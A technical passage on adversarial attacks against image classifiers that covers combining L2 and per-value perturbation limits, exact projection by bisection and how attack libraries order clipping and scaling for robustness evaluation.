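Here t is 0.6. The gain under both limits is smaller than the gain under either one alone, so the smaller of the two single-limit gains is only an upper bound. Adjusting a single-limit solution to meet the other limit doesn't give the best perturbation. Clipping the L2 solution to the cap gives (0.8, 0.447), with a gain of 2.047, and scaling the cap solution to length 1 gives (0.707, 0.707), with a gain of 2.121.

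The one-pixel classifier from the earlier sections, with weights (−2, 3, −6), behaves the same way. An L2 limit of 0.07 alone lets the attacker lower its score by up to 0.49, and a per-value cap of 0.05 alone lets the attacker lower it by up to 0.55. Under both limits, the best perturbation is about (0.027, −0.041, 0.05), which lowers the score by 0.477.

If a model relies equally on n values and ignores the rest, the upper bound is exact. With weights of size m, the attacker's gain is the smaller of ε∞mn and ε2m√n. These are equal when n = (ε2/ε∞)², which is about 254 for a cap of 8/255 and an L2 limit of 0.5. The cap restricts the attack if the model uses fewer values than that, and the L2 limit restricts it if the model uses more. For a deep network, the formula is exact only for the linear approximation near the current image.

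### Matching an L2 limit to a cap

To compare L2 and L-infinity attacks at similar strength, researchers can set ε2 to ε∞√d, the length of the longest perturbation within the cap. An L2 limit this large is redundant when both limits apply. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) uses this rule because, it claims, the L2 limit then acts just like the cap. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* also sets its L2 limit this way. That study attacked models that predict brain responses to images, and the effects of its L2 and L-infinity attacks correlated at 0.97. The correlation shows that a prediction sensitive to one attack was usually sensitive to the other, but it doesn't show that the two limits are equivalent, because an L2 attacker can still concentrate the whole length in a few values.

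Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training*, instead chose limits that give the two balls equal volume. This requires

ε2 = ε∞ × (2/√π) × Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. For large d, the result is close to 0.484 × ε∞√d. A cap of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 therefore pairs with an L2 limit of 0.8, while the longest perturbation within that cap has a length of 1.66. For images, the two rules always disagree by a factor of about two.

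The length and volume rules give different results because the length rule uses the cube's corners, which are the points farthest from the centre, while volume depends on where most of the points are. If each value's change is random and uniform between −ε∞ and ε∞, its average square is ε∞²/3, so the whole perturbation has a length of about 0.577 × ε∞√d. This is between the equal-volume limit and the worst-case length. Almost all random points in the cube therefore break an L2 limit set by the volume rule, but all of them satisfy one set by the length rule.

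Araujo and colleagues prove that the overlap between balls of equal volume shrinks towards nothing, as a share of either ball, when d grows. In two dimensions, a circle and a square of equal area with the same centre overlap over about 91 per cent of their area. With 3,072 values, the overlap is less than one part in 10²⁵. (Their proof gives the average squared change as 2/3 of ε∞² when it should be 1/3. This exaggerates how fast the overlap shrinks, but the conclusion still holds.)

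Volume is a poor guide to how much an attacker can do. On CIFAR-10, an L2 limit of 0.84 allows the same volume of perturbations as a cap of 8/255 on each value. Reducing the L2 limit to the usual 0.5 divides the volume of the L2 ball by nearly 10⁷⁰⁰, because the ratio of the radii is raised to the power of 3,072, the number of values in an image. But it reduces the largest gain an attacker can make against a linear model under the L2 limit by only 41 per cent.

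### Do attacks stay within both limits?

Attackers don't pick perturbations at random, so a tiny overlap may still contain many successful attacks. Araujo and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 0.031 and an L2 limit of 0.83. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. Of its perturbations, 70 per cent satisfied both limits against a network without adversarial training, compared with 29 per cent against a network trained on L-infinity attacks. The attack reduced both networks to zero accuracy, but fooling the second usually required a perturbation that exceeded the cap.

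PGD gave a very different result because it maximises the loss without minimising the perturbation's length. On the network without adversarial training, the largest change to any value averaged 0.075 under L2 PGD, more than twice the cap. Perturbations from L-infinity PGD had an average length of 1.4, well over the L2 limit. No perturbation from either attack satisfied the other attack's limit.

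*Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) reports the same check on four data sets, each with its own limits. Every L2 PGD perturbation also satisfied the per-value cap on two data sets, but only 0.3 and 16.0 per cent did on the other two. No L-infinity perturbation satisfied the L2 limit on any of the four. Adding a cap to an L2 attack can therefore change nothing or rule out nearly every perturbation it finds. An easy way to tell is to run the L2 attack alone and measure the largest change it makes to any value.

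### Equal caps, unequal lengths

Two attacks under the same cap can produce perturbations of very different L2 lengths. Chen, Tao and colleagues showed in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (2021) that this difference can distort comparisons between transfer attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and uses it against another, the victim, whose gradients the attacker can't see.

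Chen and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and skipped those the surrogate already misclassified. They ran seven attacks, each with a different optimisation algorithm, on four surrogates, with a per-value cap of 16 levels. They stopped each attack when the surrogate's loss reached the same preset value, and measured success as the average error rate of nine victims, three of which had adversarial training. To compare perturbation lengths across image sizes, they used the root-mean-square error (RMSE), ‖δ‖₂/√d, which can't exceed 16 levels under this cap.

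| Attack | Typical RMSE, in levels | L2 length on a 224×224 image |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7 | 10.7 |
| PGD with momentum (MI-PGD and NI-PGD) | 12 | 18.3 |
| Fast gradient sign method, Square attack | 16 | 24.3 |

Momentum attacks carry part of each step into the next. Their perturbations were about 70 per cent longer than PGD's, and those in the last row were about 130 per cent longer. According to Chen and colleagues, PGD's perturbations fall short of the maximum length because its gradients are large for a few pixels and small for most, which leaves many pixels below the cap. They think the fast gradient sign method's longer perturbations explain why it often transfers better than PGD, although PGD is the stronger attack on the surrogate.

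In the main comparison, attacks with a higher RMSE generally transferred better, though plain gradient descent was a slight exception. Chen and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewarded a higher RMSE, and transfer improved for every attack and surrogate. When they tuned all the attacks to an RMSE of 15, almost all of them had similar success rates for each surrogate.

The last result is weaker than it looks. An RMSE of 15 under a cap of 16 forces most changes close to the cap, so the attacks can differ in little except the signs of those changes. The attacks might still differ at an RMSE of 7. The measured lengths also depend on the procedure. When Chen and colleagues stopped every attack at the same surrogate loss, the momentum methods produced the shortest perturbations of the seven attacks, but in the typical figures above, their perturbations are much longer than PGD's. The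 paper doesn't explain the reversal. The experiment with the extra loss term is better evidence that length itself matters, because it directly changed the length of each attack's perturbations.

The following year, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, found a similar pattern on commercial image-recognition services from Alibaba, Amazon, Baidu and Google. They tested 36,000 adversarial images made in 180 settings. The misclassification rate correlated at more than 0.8 with the perturbation's L2 length, but at most 0.41 with its largest change per value. Attacks that changed some values a lot but had a short L2 length hardly transferred. However, these attacks are designed to find the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate, so their images barely cross its decision boundary, which may be why they fail elsewhere.

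Mao and colleagues also ran a test without gradients. They moved every value by +0.1 or −0.1 at random, which gives the greatest possible L2 length under a cap of 0.1, and tried up to 1,000 patterns per image until one fooled the surrogate. These images had error rates of 39.1 per cent on Google's service, 36.7 per cent on Baidu's, 25.4 per cent on Alibaba's and 16.5 per cent on Amazon's. Many gradient-based attacks with the same cap did worse. But a change of 0.1 is more than 25 levels, so some of these errors may come from heavy noise rather than from anything specific that transferred from the surrogate.

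Using an L2 limit instead of a per-value cap can also change which attack ranks best. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), a benchmark of transfer attacks, one method did consistently worse than the basic iterative attack under an L2 limit but not under a cap. The best method of training the surrogate also differed between the two limits. Other rankings stayed the same, so the choice of algorithm still matters under an L2 limit.

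Chen and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at both the same cap and the same L2 length, and reporting the RMSE. Their cap of 16/255 was common at the time, but *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) notes that newer studies have moved to 8/255 and even 4/255. A smaller cap lowers the maximum L2 length proportionally, but a perturbation's actual length can still be less than half of that maximum or close to it.

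### A cap combined with a limit on changed pixels

In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) combined a per-value cap with a limit on the number of pixels that may change, an approach they credit to an earlier method called SparseFool. Without a cap, their attack could fool a classifier by changing 0.04 per cent of the pixels in one photograph, but the changes were clearly visible. With a cap, it changed 2.7 per cent of the pixels, and some changes were still visible because even a small change stands out against a uniform background such as sky. Croce and Hein then replaced the fixed cap with one that depends on the contrast around each pixel, which hid the changes in their examples.

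The nearest feasible point is easy to compute for this pair of limits. The attacker clips every value to the cap and the valid range, then calculates how much each pixel's clipped change reduces the squared distance to the desired image. The attacker keeps the changes to the k pixels with the largest reductions and restores the rest to their original values. This works because each pixel contributes a separate term to the squared distance. An L2 limit makes the size of one change depend on all the others, so it needs a different calculation.

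Limiting the number of changed pixels and capping the change to each value also limits the perturbation's L2 norm. In a colour image, 84 pixels contain 252 values, so if only those values change, each by at most 8/255, the L2 norm is at most 0.498. All such perturbations therefore satisfy the combined limits of 8/255 per value and ε2 = 0.5. The combined limits also allow perturbations that change every pixel slightly, which an 84-pixel limit rules out.

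## Is clipping followed by L2 scaling a true projection?

Clipping a perturbation to the cap and then scaling it to the L2 limit is not generally a true projection. The result always satisfies both limits, but it is not generally the nearest perturbation that does, which takes a little more work to find. The same is true of scaling first and then clipping.

Let v be the perturbation just after a gradient step, before the attack enforces either limit. Clip-then-scale enforces the per-value cap on v and then the L2 limit, while scale-then-clip does the reverse.

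### Why one pass is always feasible

Clip-then-scale first clips every change to at most ε∞ in size. It then multiplies all the changes by the same number between 0 and 1, which can't make any of them larger. The perturbation therefore still satisfies the cap, and its L2 length is at most ε2.

In scale-then-clip, the perturbation has a length of at most ε2 before clipping. Clipping leaves each change alone or moves it towards zero, so the sum of the squared changes doesn't grow, and the perturbation stays within the L2 limit.

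*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., 2023) proves the same thing for an L2 limit combined with the valid range. Where clipping comes last, the proof uses the fact that projecting two points onto a convex set (one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points) never moves them farther apart. The zero perturbation is already allowed, so projection leaves it where it is, and v can't end up farther from zero than it started.

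Both arguments hold only if every value is allowed to stay unchanged. Suppose a rule required each change to lie between 0.6 and 1, with an L2 limit of 1. Clipping (2, 0) would give (1, 0.6), and scaling that to length 1 would give (0.857, 0.514), which breaks the lower bound of 0.6. The cap, the L2 limit and the valid range all allow the unchanged image, so this problem doesn't arise.

The guarantees about the image depend only on the perturbation satisfying both limits, so they hold whether the attack clips or scales first. However, an inexact projection can weaken the attack, and a weaker attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

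### Why neither order gives the nearest point

Take v = (2, 1), a cap of 0.8 and an L2 limit of 1, the numbers from the linear example in the previous section. Clip-then-scale goes through (0.8, 0.8), and scale-then-clip goes through (0.894, 0.447):

| Method | Result | Length | Distance from v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip, then scale | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 1.326 |
| Scale, then clip | (0.8, 0.447) | 0.917 | 1.321 |
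| True projection | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1.265 |

Scaling after clipping shrinks every value, including those already at the cap. Clipping brings the first change to 0.8, its correct value, but scaling then reduces it to 0.707. The second change ends up too large.

Scaling and then clipping leaves the perturbation's L2 norm below the limit. Scaling brings the norm to the limit, but clipping then shrinks the first change without enlarging the second to compensate.

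Either order can be exact for a particular v, as these examples with the same two limits show:

| v | Clip, then scale | Scale, then clip | True projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.243) | (0.8, 0.5) |
| (0.9, 0.7) | (0.753, 0.659) | (0.789, 0.614) | (0.789, 0.614) |

Clipping (2, 0.5) gives a perturbation that is already short enough. It is the nearest point that satisfies the cap, and it also satisfies the L2 limit, so no feasible point can be nearer. For (0.9, 0.7), scaling alone brings both changes under the cap, so the scaled point is the nearest feasible point for the same reason. Clipping followed by scaling can miss the nearest feasible point when clipping alone leaves the perturbation too long and scaling alone leaves a change above the cap.

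The errors look different in an image with thousands of values. Consider a 32×32 colour image with a cap of eight levels and an L2 limit of 0.5. Suppose the gradient step leaves 50 values changed by 15 levels each and the other 3,022 changed by 2.5 levels each:

| | Change to the 50 values, in levels | Change to the other 3,022, in levels | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before projection | 15 | 2.5 | 0.681 |
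| Clip, then scale | 6.9 | 2.14 | 0.5 |
| Scale, then clip | 8 | 1.84 | 0.454 |
| True projection | 8 | 2.08 | 0.5 |

For a linear model whose weights are proportional to v, clip-then-scale falls 1.6 per cent short of the best possible gain here, and scale-then-clip falls 8.4 per cent short. Scale-then-clip loses a little on each of 3,022 values, which reduces the gain more than clip-then-scale's loss of about one level on each of 50. With other gradients the comparison can reverse. In the two-value example with v = (2, 1), scale-then-clip lands slightly nearer to v.

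### The exact projection

The nearest feasible point z minimises

(z₁ − v₁)² + … + (z_d − v_d)²

subject to lᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every value and z₁² + … + z_d² ≤ ε2². Here lᵢ and uᵢ are the lowest and highest changes allowed to value i. They are −ε∞ and ε∞ under the cap alone, and closer to zero where the valid range leaves less room.

The L2 limit is what ties the values together. The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces it with a price, λ ≥ 0, on squared length. The quantity to minimise becomes

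Σ(zᵢ − vᵢ)² + λ(Σzᵢ² − ε2²).

With λ fixed, each value is a separate problem, which is to minimise (zᵢ − vᵢ)² + λzᵢ². Setting the derivative to zero gives zᵢ = vᵢ/(1 + λ). The expression is a parabola in zᵢ, so if that point lies outside the allowed interval, the best choice is the nearer end of the interval. The solution is therefore

zᵢ = clip(vᵢ/(1 + λ), lᵢ, uᵢ).

The last step is to choose λ. If clipping v alone satisfies the L2 limit, λ is 0. Otherwise λ is the positive number that makes the length of z exactly ε2.

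No other feasible point y is nearer to v than z is. The squared length of y is at most ε2², so adding λ(Σyᵢ² − ε2²) to its squared distance from v gives a total no greater than that squared distance. z minimises this total, so the total for y is at least the total for z. The total for z equals its squared distance from v, because the added term is zero when either λ is zero or z has length exactly ε2, and one of these always holds. The squared distance from v to y is therefore at least the squared distance from v to z.

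For v = (2, 1), the right λ is 2/3. Dividing v by 1 + λ gives (1.2, 0.6), and clipping gives (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1.

The exact projection also scales and then clips, but with a different scaling factor. Plain scale-then-clip multiplies v by ε2/‖v‖₂, or 0.447 here, so that the L2 length equals ε2 before clipping, while the exact projection multiplies v by 0.6 so that the length equals ε2 after clipping. When the L2 limit binds, the formula has the same form as the worst-case perturbation for a linear model in the previous section, with v in place of the weights and 1/(1 + λ) in place of t.

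*Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) states that this projection has a closed form for an L2 limit with bounds on each value. The supplement to a later version of the paper, *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, derives the formula from the Lagrangian. The formula is not fully closed-form, because λ must be found by numerical search. The paper uses the bounds only to enforce the valid range, but the derivation works for any bounds, so it also covers a per-value cap.

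#### Finding λ by bisection

Raising λ shrinks vᵢ/(1 + λ) for every value, so the length after clipping never increases. An attack can therefore find λ by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain the answer. The supplement gives the interval from 0 to ‖v‖₂/ε2 − 1. At the upper end, v/(1 + λ) has length ε2 before clipping, and clipping can only shorten it, so the correct λ can't be higher.

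```
project(v, l, u, ε2):
    z = clip(v, l, u)
    if length(z) ≤ ε2:
        return z
    low = 0
    high = length(v)/ε2 − 1
    repeat 30 times:
        λ = (low + high)/2
        z = clip(v/(1 + λ), l, u)
        if length(z) > ε2:
            low = λ
        else:
            high = λ
    return clip(v/(1 + high), l, u)
```

For v = (2, 1), the search starts with λ between 0 and 1.236. The midpoint, 0.618, gives (0.8, 0.618), which is slightly too long at 1.011, so λ must be higher. The next midpoint, 0.927, gives (0.8, 0.519), which is too short at 0.954. The interval then narrows toward 2/3. Returning the result for the upper end keeps the answer within the L2 limit, apart from rounding errors, even if the search stops early.

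Each halving takes one pass through the image's values, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to d. Thirty halvings shrink the interval by a factor of about a billion. On a 224×224 colour image, they take about 4.5 million clipping operations, whereas computing one gradient of a typical image classifier takes billions of arithmetic operations. The extra computation is therefore a weak reason to avoid an exact projection.

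The same kind of search works for other pairs of limits. *Efficient Euclidean Projections onto the Intersection of Norm Balls* (Yu, Su and Fei-Fei, 2012) reduces projection onto the intersection of two norm balls to finding one root of a monotonic function, again by bisection. One of the two limits is always on the L1 norm, so the result doesn't cover an L2 limit combined with a per-value cap.

### Why repeating the two steps doesn't help

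Repeating the clipping and scaling doesn't turn an inexact result into the true projection. This method is called alternating projections, and for sets that overlap it leads to a point that lies in all of them, but not necessarily the nearest one. With a cap and an L2 limit, the first pass already gives a point that satisfies both, such as (0.707, 0.707), so further passes leave it unchanged.

Dykstra's algorithm does converge to the nearest point. Before repeating either operation, it adds back what that operation last removed. In the example, the first clipping removes (1.2, 0.2), and the first scaling removes about (0.093, 0.093), leaving (0.707, 0.707). The algorithm then adds back (1.2, 0.2) and clips (1.907, 0.907), rather than clipping (0.707, 0.707), which already satisfies the cap. It likewise adds back (0.093, 0.093) before scaling again.

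The corrections leave the result at (0.707, 0.707) through the first three passes. The fourth pass gives (0.733, 0.680), and the twentieth gives about (0.799, 0.601). Each later pass removes only about a fifth of the remaining error, whereas a step of bisection takes a similar amount of computation and halves the interval for λ. Dykstra's algorithm is more useful for combinations of convex limits whose joint projection has no convenient formula.

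### Which pairs of limits allow a simple sequence?

Liang and colleagues prove two results about common attacks, which usually enforce one norm limit together with the valid range. For a cap and the valid range, clipping to both, in either order, gives the true projection, because each limit confines every value separately to an interval. Suppose a value of 0.98 may change by at most 0.03, and the gradient step would add 0.05. Clipping to the cap reduces the change to +0.03, and clipping to the valid range then reduces it to +0.02. Clipping to the valid range first gives +0.02, which is already within the cap. Liang and colleagues cover every case with a general theorem about when two one-dimensional operations of this kind combine exactly.

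For an L2 limit and the valid range, they prove only that clipping and scaling give a feasible point in either order. Their counterexample is a drawing of a circle cut by a square. The nearest feasible point is a corner where the two boundaries meet, and neither order produces it. The point (0.8, 0.6) in the earlier example is the same kind of corner.

Liang and colleagues also report, without giving measurements, that clipping to the valid range first approximates the true projection much better than scaling first. The image-sized example above supports this, although it uses a cap and an invented gradient.

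### Does the error weaken attacks?

PGD projects after every step, so the error depends on the step length. The previous perturbation was feasible, so the exact projection and both sequences would leave it unchanged. None of the three methods moves two points farther apart, so each puts the new perturbation within one step length of the old one. The exact and sequential results can therefore differ by at most two step lengths, which is very little when the steps are short.

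Small errors can still add up over many steps. To see how much, return to the previous section's linear model with weights (2, 1), under the same two limits. The best possible gain is 2.2, and PGD with the exact projection reaches it at any constant step length. With the sequential methods, PGD settles at a point with a lower gain:

| Length of each step | Clip, then scale | Scale, then clip | Exact projection |
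|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.124 | 2.142 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.161 | 2.166 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 2.196 | 2.196 | 2.2 |

An attack that clips and then scales can't stay at the best point, (0.8, 0.6). A further step pushes the first change over the cap, clipping brings it back to 0.8, and scaling then reduces it below 0.8. The attack settles where the increase from the step and the reduction from scaling cancel out. Shorter steps cut the resulting loss from as much as 3.5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

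Wang and colleagues prove that their attack converges to a stationary point, where no small allowed move gives a first-order improvement. They assume an exact projection at each step, so the proof doesn't cover an attack that clips and then scales.

#### Evidence from L1 attacks

The best experimental evidence concerns the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) studied attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L1 limit of 12. Two earlier L1 versions of PGD, SLIDE and one by Maini and colleagues, projected onto the L1 ball and then clipped to the valid range.

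L1 projection shrinks every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, until their total size is within the limit. For example, suppose the original image has two values, 0.9 and 0, with v = (1, 1) and an L1 limit of 1. The first value can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches the top of the valid range.

| Method | Result | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| L1 projection, then clip to the valid range | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.6 |
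| Clip to the valid range, then L1 projection | (0.05, 0.95) | 1 |
| True projection | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 |

Projecting onto the L1 ball first leaves 40 per cent of the budget unused in this case. Croce and Hein prove that this order never gives a larger total change than the exact projection, and that under fairly weak conditions it gives a strictly smaller one. The attack then has difficulty reaching parts of the feasible set. In their simulations of attack steps from random images, when a step changed fewer than 50 values, the exact projection stayed on the surface of the L1 ball, while the sequential result fell far inside it. SLIDE is within this range, since it changes about 31 values per step on CIFAR-10.

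The exact projection takes little extra time. Croce and Hein compute it by sorting the points at which each value reaches a bound or zero. This takes on the order of d log d operations, the same as projecting onto the L1 ball alone.

Croce and Hein then ran each attack with both projections for 100 iterations on 1,000 test images and two models. The exact projection raised the loss and lowered robust accuracy in almost all cases. The improvement was slight for the two earlier attacks and large for L1-APGD, the paper's new attack. Croce and Hein also conclude that earlier work overestimated robustness to L1 attacks, but the projection isn't the only reason. L1-APGD also sets how many values to change and how far to move them, so only comparisons of the same attack with both projections isolate the projection's effect.

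A later test found almost no effect. In Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, the attacker faces an L1 limit averaging 4/255 per value, a separate cap on each pixel's values of around 12/255, and the valid range. The attack clips to the caps, then to the valid range, and finally projects onto the L1 ball. As a check, Shirian and Vadaei replaced this sequence with the exact projection onto all three limits:

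| Data set | Images | Success with the sequence | Success with the exact projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 19.6% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 37.9% | 37.7% |
| ImageNet | 500 | 36.8% | 37.2% |

Each difference is a net two images. The sequence did slightly better on two of the three data sets, which is possible because the feasible point nearest to v isn't necessarily the one with the highest loss.

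These findings are compatible because the two papers tested opposite orders. Croce and Hein found that projecting onto the L1 ball first and clipping afterwards leaves part of the L1 limit unused. Shirian and Vadaei clipped first, so their final projection could use the whole limit when the clipped perturbation exceeded it. Step length may also matter. L1-APGD begins with steps as long as the whole L1 limit, while Shirian and Vadaei's attack moves each value by about 2/255 at first and by less later.

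Neither experiment tests an L2 limit with a per-value cap. Croce and Hein expected the valid range to matter most for L1, since the usual L1 limit is much larger than the usual L2 limit or cap. But a cap of 8/255 restricts every value in the image, while the valid range restricts only those near 0 or 1, so the cap could interfere with an L2 limit far more often. A direct test would run the same L2 attack and cap with each projection and compare the robust accuracies.

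### Which order do attack libraries use?

According to Liang and colleagues, early attacks generally projected onto the norm ball first and then clipped to the valid range. They say that AutoAttack now reverses this order in the L2 version of Auto-PGD (APGD), an attack that adjusts its own step size, by clipping first and then scaling.

Torchattacks, a software library of attacks, uses a different order from the one Liang and colleagues report for AutoAttack. Its version of APGD, which cites AutoAttack's code repository as a source, scales the perturbation to the L2 limit first and then clips the image to the range from 0 to 1. It does this twice in each iteration, once after the gradient step and again after mixing in part of the previous movement. Liang and colleagues may still be right about AutoAttack, because a reimplementation can differ from its original. But readers can't tell from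 the name "APGD" alone which order an evaluation used.

The simpler L2 version of PGD in Torchattacks also scales before clipping. Its default step length is a fifth of the L2 limit, as is the longest step in the linear example above. The library's APGD begins with steps twice as long as the L2 limit and halves them when progress stalls, so any projection error should be largest early in the search.

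The L2 versions of PGD and APGD clip only to the valid range. APGD users choose either an L-infinity or an L2 limit, and the L2 version of PGD has no setting for a per-value cap. To attack a model under both limits, users have to change the projection step in the code. They can replace the lines that scale and clip with the bisection routine, setting lᵢ and uᵢ to enforce both the cap and the valid range.

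## How is the result kept a valid image?

An image file can't store a red intensity of 1.02, so an attack has to keep every value of the altered image between 0 and 1. The simplest way is to merge this valid range with the cap, which gives each value its own interval of allowed changes. These intervals supply the bounds lᵢ and uᵢ for the exact projection in the previous section:

lᵢ = max(−ε∞, −xᵢ)

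uᵢ = min(ε∞, 1 − xᵢ).

Under a cap of 8/255, a value of 0.99 may fall by the full 0.031 but rise by only 0.01. In units of 1/255, the intervals for different original values are:

| Original value | Lowest change | Highest change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | −8 | 8 |
| 0.99 | −8 | 2.55 |
| 1 | −8 | 0 |

Clipping the perturbation to these intervals enforces the cap and the valid range together.

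Very dark and very bright images give the attacker less room because many of their values can move in only one direction. Suppose every value in an image is at its maximum of 1, making it pure white, and a linear model's weights are all the same size, half positive and half negative. The attacker can raise the score only by darkening the values with negative weights, so the largest gain under a per-value cap falls by half. Under an L2 limit alone it falls by 29 per cent, because the attacker can darken those values further to use the full L2 length.

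For any cap ε∞ up to 0.5, requiring values to stay between 0 and 1 leaves the maximum L2 length of the perturbation at ε∞√d and the minimum PSNR unchanged. Every value in this range is at least 0.5 away from one end, so it can change by the full cap in at least one direction.

### The original must be valid too

All of this assumes the original image is valid. Some resizing methods overshoot at sharp edges and can produce a value such as 1.02. Under a cap of 8/255, that value must change by between −0.031 and −0.02 to become valid. Zero is outside that interval, so leaving the image unchanged is not allowed, and the earlier proof that clipping and scaling always satisfy both limits no longer applies. If the original value is 1.05, no change within the cap is large enough to make it valid. Code that clips to the cap and then to the valid range would return 1, a change of −0.05, and break the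 cap without warning.

The TensorFlow version of the PGD attack in CleverHans, a software library of attacks, can catch this mistake by checking that the original image lies within the range the user has specified. If the user specifies no range, which is the default, the attack neither checks the original nor clamps the result.

When a range of valid values is set, the attack clamps the image to it after the gradient step, projects the change onto the norm ball, and clamps again. According to a comment in the code, the last clamp only removes small numerical errors. That is correct if the original image is valid, because the projection never moves a value farther from its original.

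### Clamping, substitution and gradient masking

Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to keep pixel values in the valid range. The first clamps the altered image after each optimisation step. They warn that this can work poorly with optimisers that use momentum, because clamping changes the image without updating the stored momentum.

The second way puts the clamp inside the function that the attack differentiates, so the attack optimises the loss at clip(x + δ, 0, 1). This can stop a value from moving. For example, if the original value is 0.99 and the change is +0.031, which the cap allows, the sum is 1.021 and the clamp reduces it to 1. A slightly larger or smaller change would also give 1, so the gradient of the loss with respect to that change is exactly zero. It stays zero even if changes to other values later make it better to darken this one. Clamping the stored image between gradient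 computations avoids the problem, because the next gradient is computed at a value that is in range.

The third way is a change of variables. The attack searches over an unrestricted number wᵢ for each value and sets the altered value to

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, lies between −1 and 1. This keeps x′ᵢ between 0 and 1 for any w, so any optimiser can search over w without clamping. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks*, a 2025 paper on a type of network layer meant to resist attacks, still presents the attack in this form.

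Carlini and Wagner tested the three methods on 1,000 handwritten digits with their shortest-perturbation attack. With the loss they found most effective, every attack succeeded, and the average L2 lengths were:

| Method | Random target label | Hardest target label |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp after each step | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clamp inside the loss | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| Change of variables | 3.47 | 6.03 |

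For a random target, clamping inside the loss made the perturbations about a fifth longer than the other two methods did, and those two were nearly equal. With some of the weaker losses, the methods differed far more in both perturbation length and success rate, so the near-tie depends on a good choice of loss.

With the change of variables, a step in wᵢ moves the altered value less when that value is near either end of the range. A small step h moves x′ᵢ by about 2x′ᵢ(1 − x′ᵢ)h, which is 0.5h for a mid-grey value and about 0.02h for a value of 0.99. An original value of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite wᵢ. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by scaling with a number slightly larger than ½.

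The same substitution can enforce the cap as well, if the attack sets

δᵢ = (lᵢ + uᵢ)/2 + ((uᵢ − lᵢ)/2) × tanh(wᵢ).

Every δᵢ then stays inside its merged interval. An L2 limit still needs separate treatment.

CleverHans offers a refinement of clamping called `clip_grad`. It ignores gradient components where a value is already at the edge of the valid range and the step would push it further out. With the sign steps used under a cap, this makes no difference, since each value moves independently and the clamp would cancel the blocked move anyway. With L2 steps it can matter. Suppose the gradient for two values is (0.8, 0.6), the step length is 0.1, and the first value is already 1:

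| Method | Intended step | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp only | (0.08, 0.06) | (0, 0.06) |
| Mask, normalise, then step | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) |

Without the mask, the blocked value uses up part of the step. The attack can still reach the same result, but it needs more iterations, which matters when an evaluation allows only a fixed number.

Clamping can also spoil a step aimed at a particular point. DeepFool, an earlier attack, approximates the model's decision boundary by a flat surface, moves to the nearest point on it, and then clamps. Suppose the image has values (0.9, 0.5) and the boundary is where they add up to 1.8. The nearest point is (1.1, 0.7), and clamping gives (1, 0.7), which falls short of the boundary. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, use the same kind of approximation but build the bounds lᵢ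 and uᵢ into the projection, which gives (1, 0.8). If no point within the bounds reaches the boundary, their method moves each value to whichever end of its interval brings the image closest to the boundary.

### Why limits belong in raw units

Many classifiers take inputs on a scale other than 0 to 1. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) describes the usual preparation: some networks only divide the stored intensities by 255, others use a range such as −1 to 1, and others subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation for each colour channel.

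A limit applied after normalisation has a different size in raw pixel values. If z = (x − μ)/σ, a change of ε in z is a change of σε in x. Many ImageNet models use standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for red, green and blue, so a cap of 8/255 on the normalised values allows each raw value to change by only about 1.8 levels instead of eight. An L2 limit of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.11. If the values are instead scaled to run from −1 to 1, the 8/255 cap allows four levels. Reporting the usual limits but applying them to normalised values would make the model look much more robust than it is.

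Normalisation also changes the valid range. For red, these models usually subtract a mean of 0.485 and divide by a standard deviation of 0.229, so a raw range of 0 to 1 becomes roughly −2.12 to 2.25. Clamping the normalised values to the range 0 to 1 would force every raw red value into the range 0.485 to 0.714 and ruin the image.

The simplest remedy is to treat normalisation as the first layer of the model. The attack then works entirely on raw values:

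```
l = max(-ε∞, -x)
u = min(ε∞, 1 - x)
repeat:
    g = gradient of loss(model(normalise(x + δ)), y) with respect to δ
    δ = project(δ + step(g), l, u, ε2)
```

Automatic differentiation carries the gradient back through the normalisation, so the attack needs no separate correction for the standard deviations.

### Rounding to 256 levels

Saving an altered image in an 8-bit file rounds each value to a multiple of 1/255. Rounding to the nearest level moves each value by at most 0.5/255, so it changes an image with d values by at most 0.5√d/255 in L2 length. This limit is 0.109 for a 32×32 colour image and 0.76 for a 224×224 one. If the rounding errors are spread evenly within half a level either way, the typical lengths are about 0.063 and 0.44.

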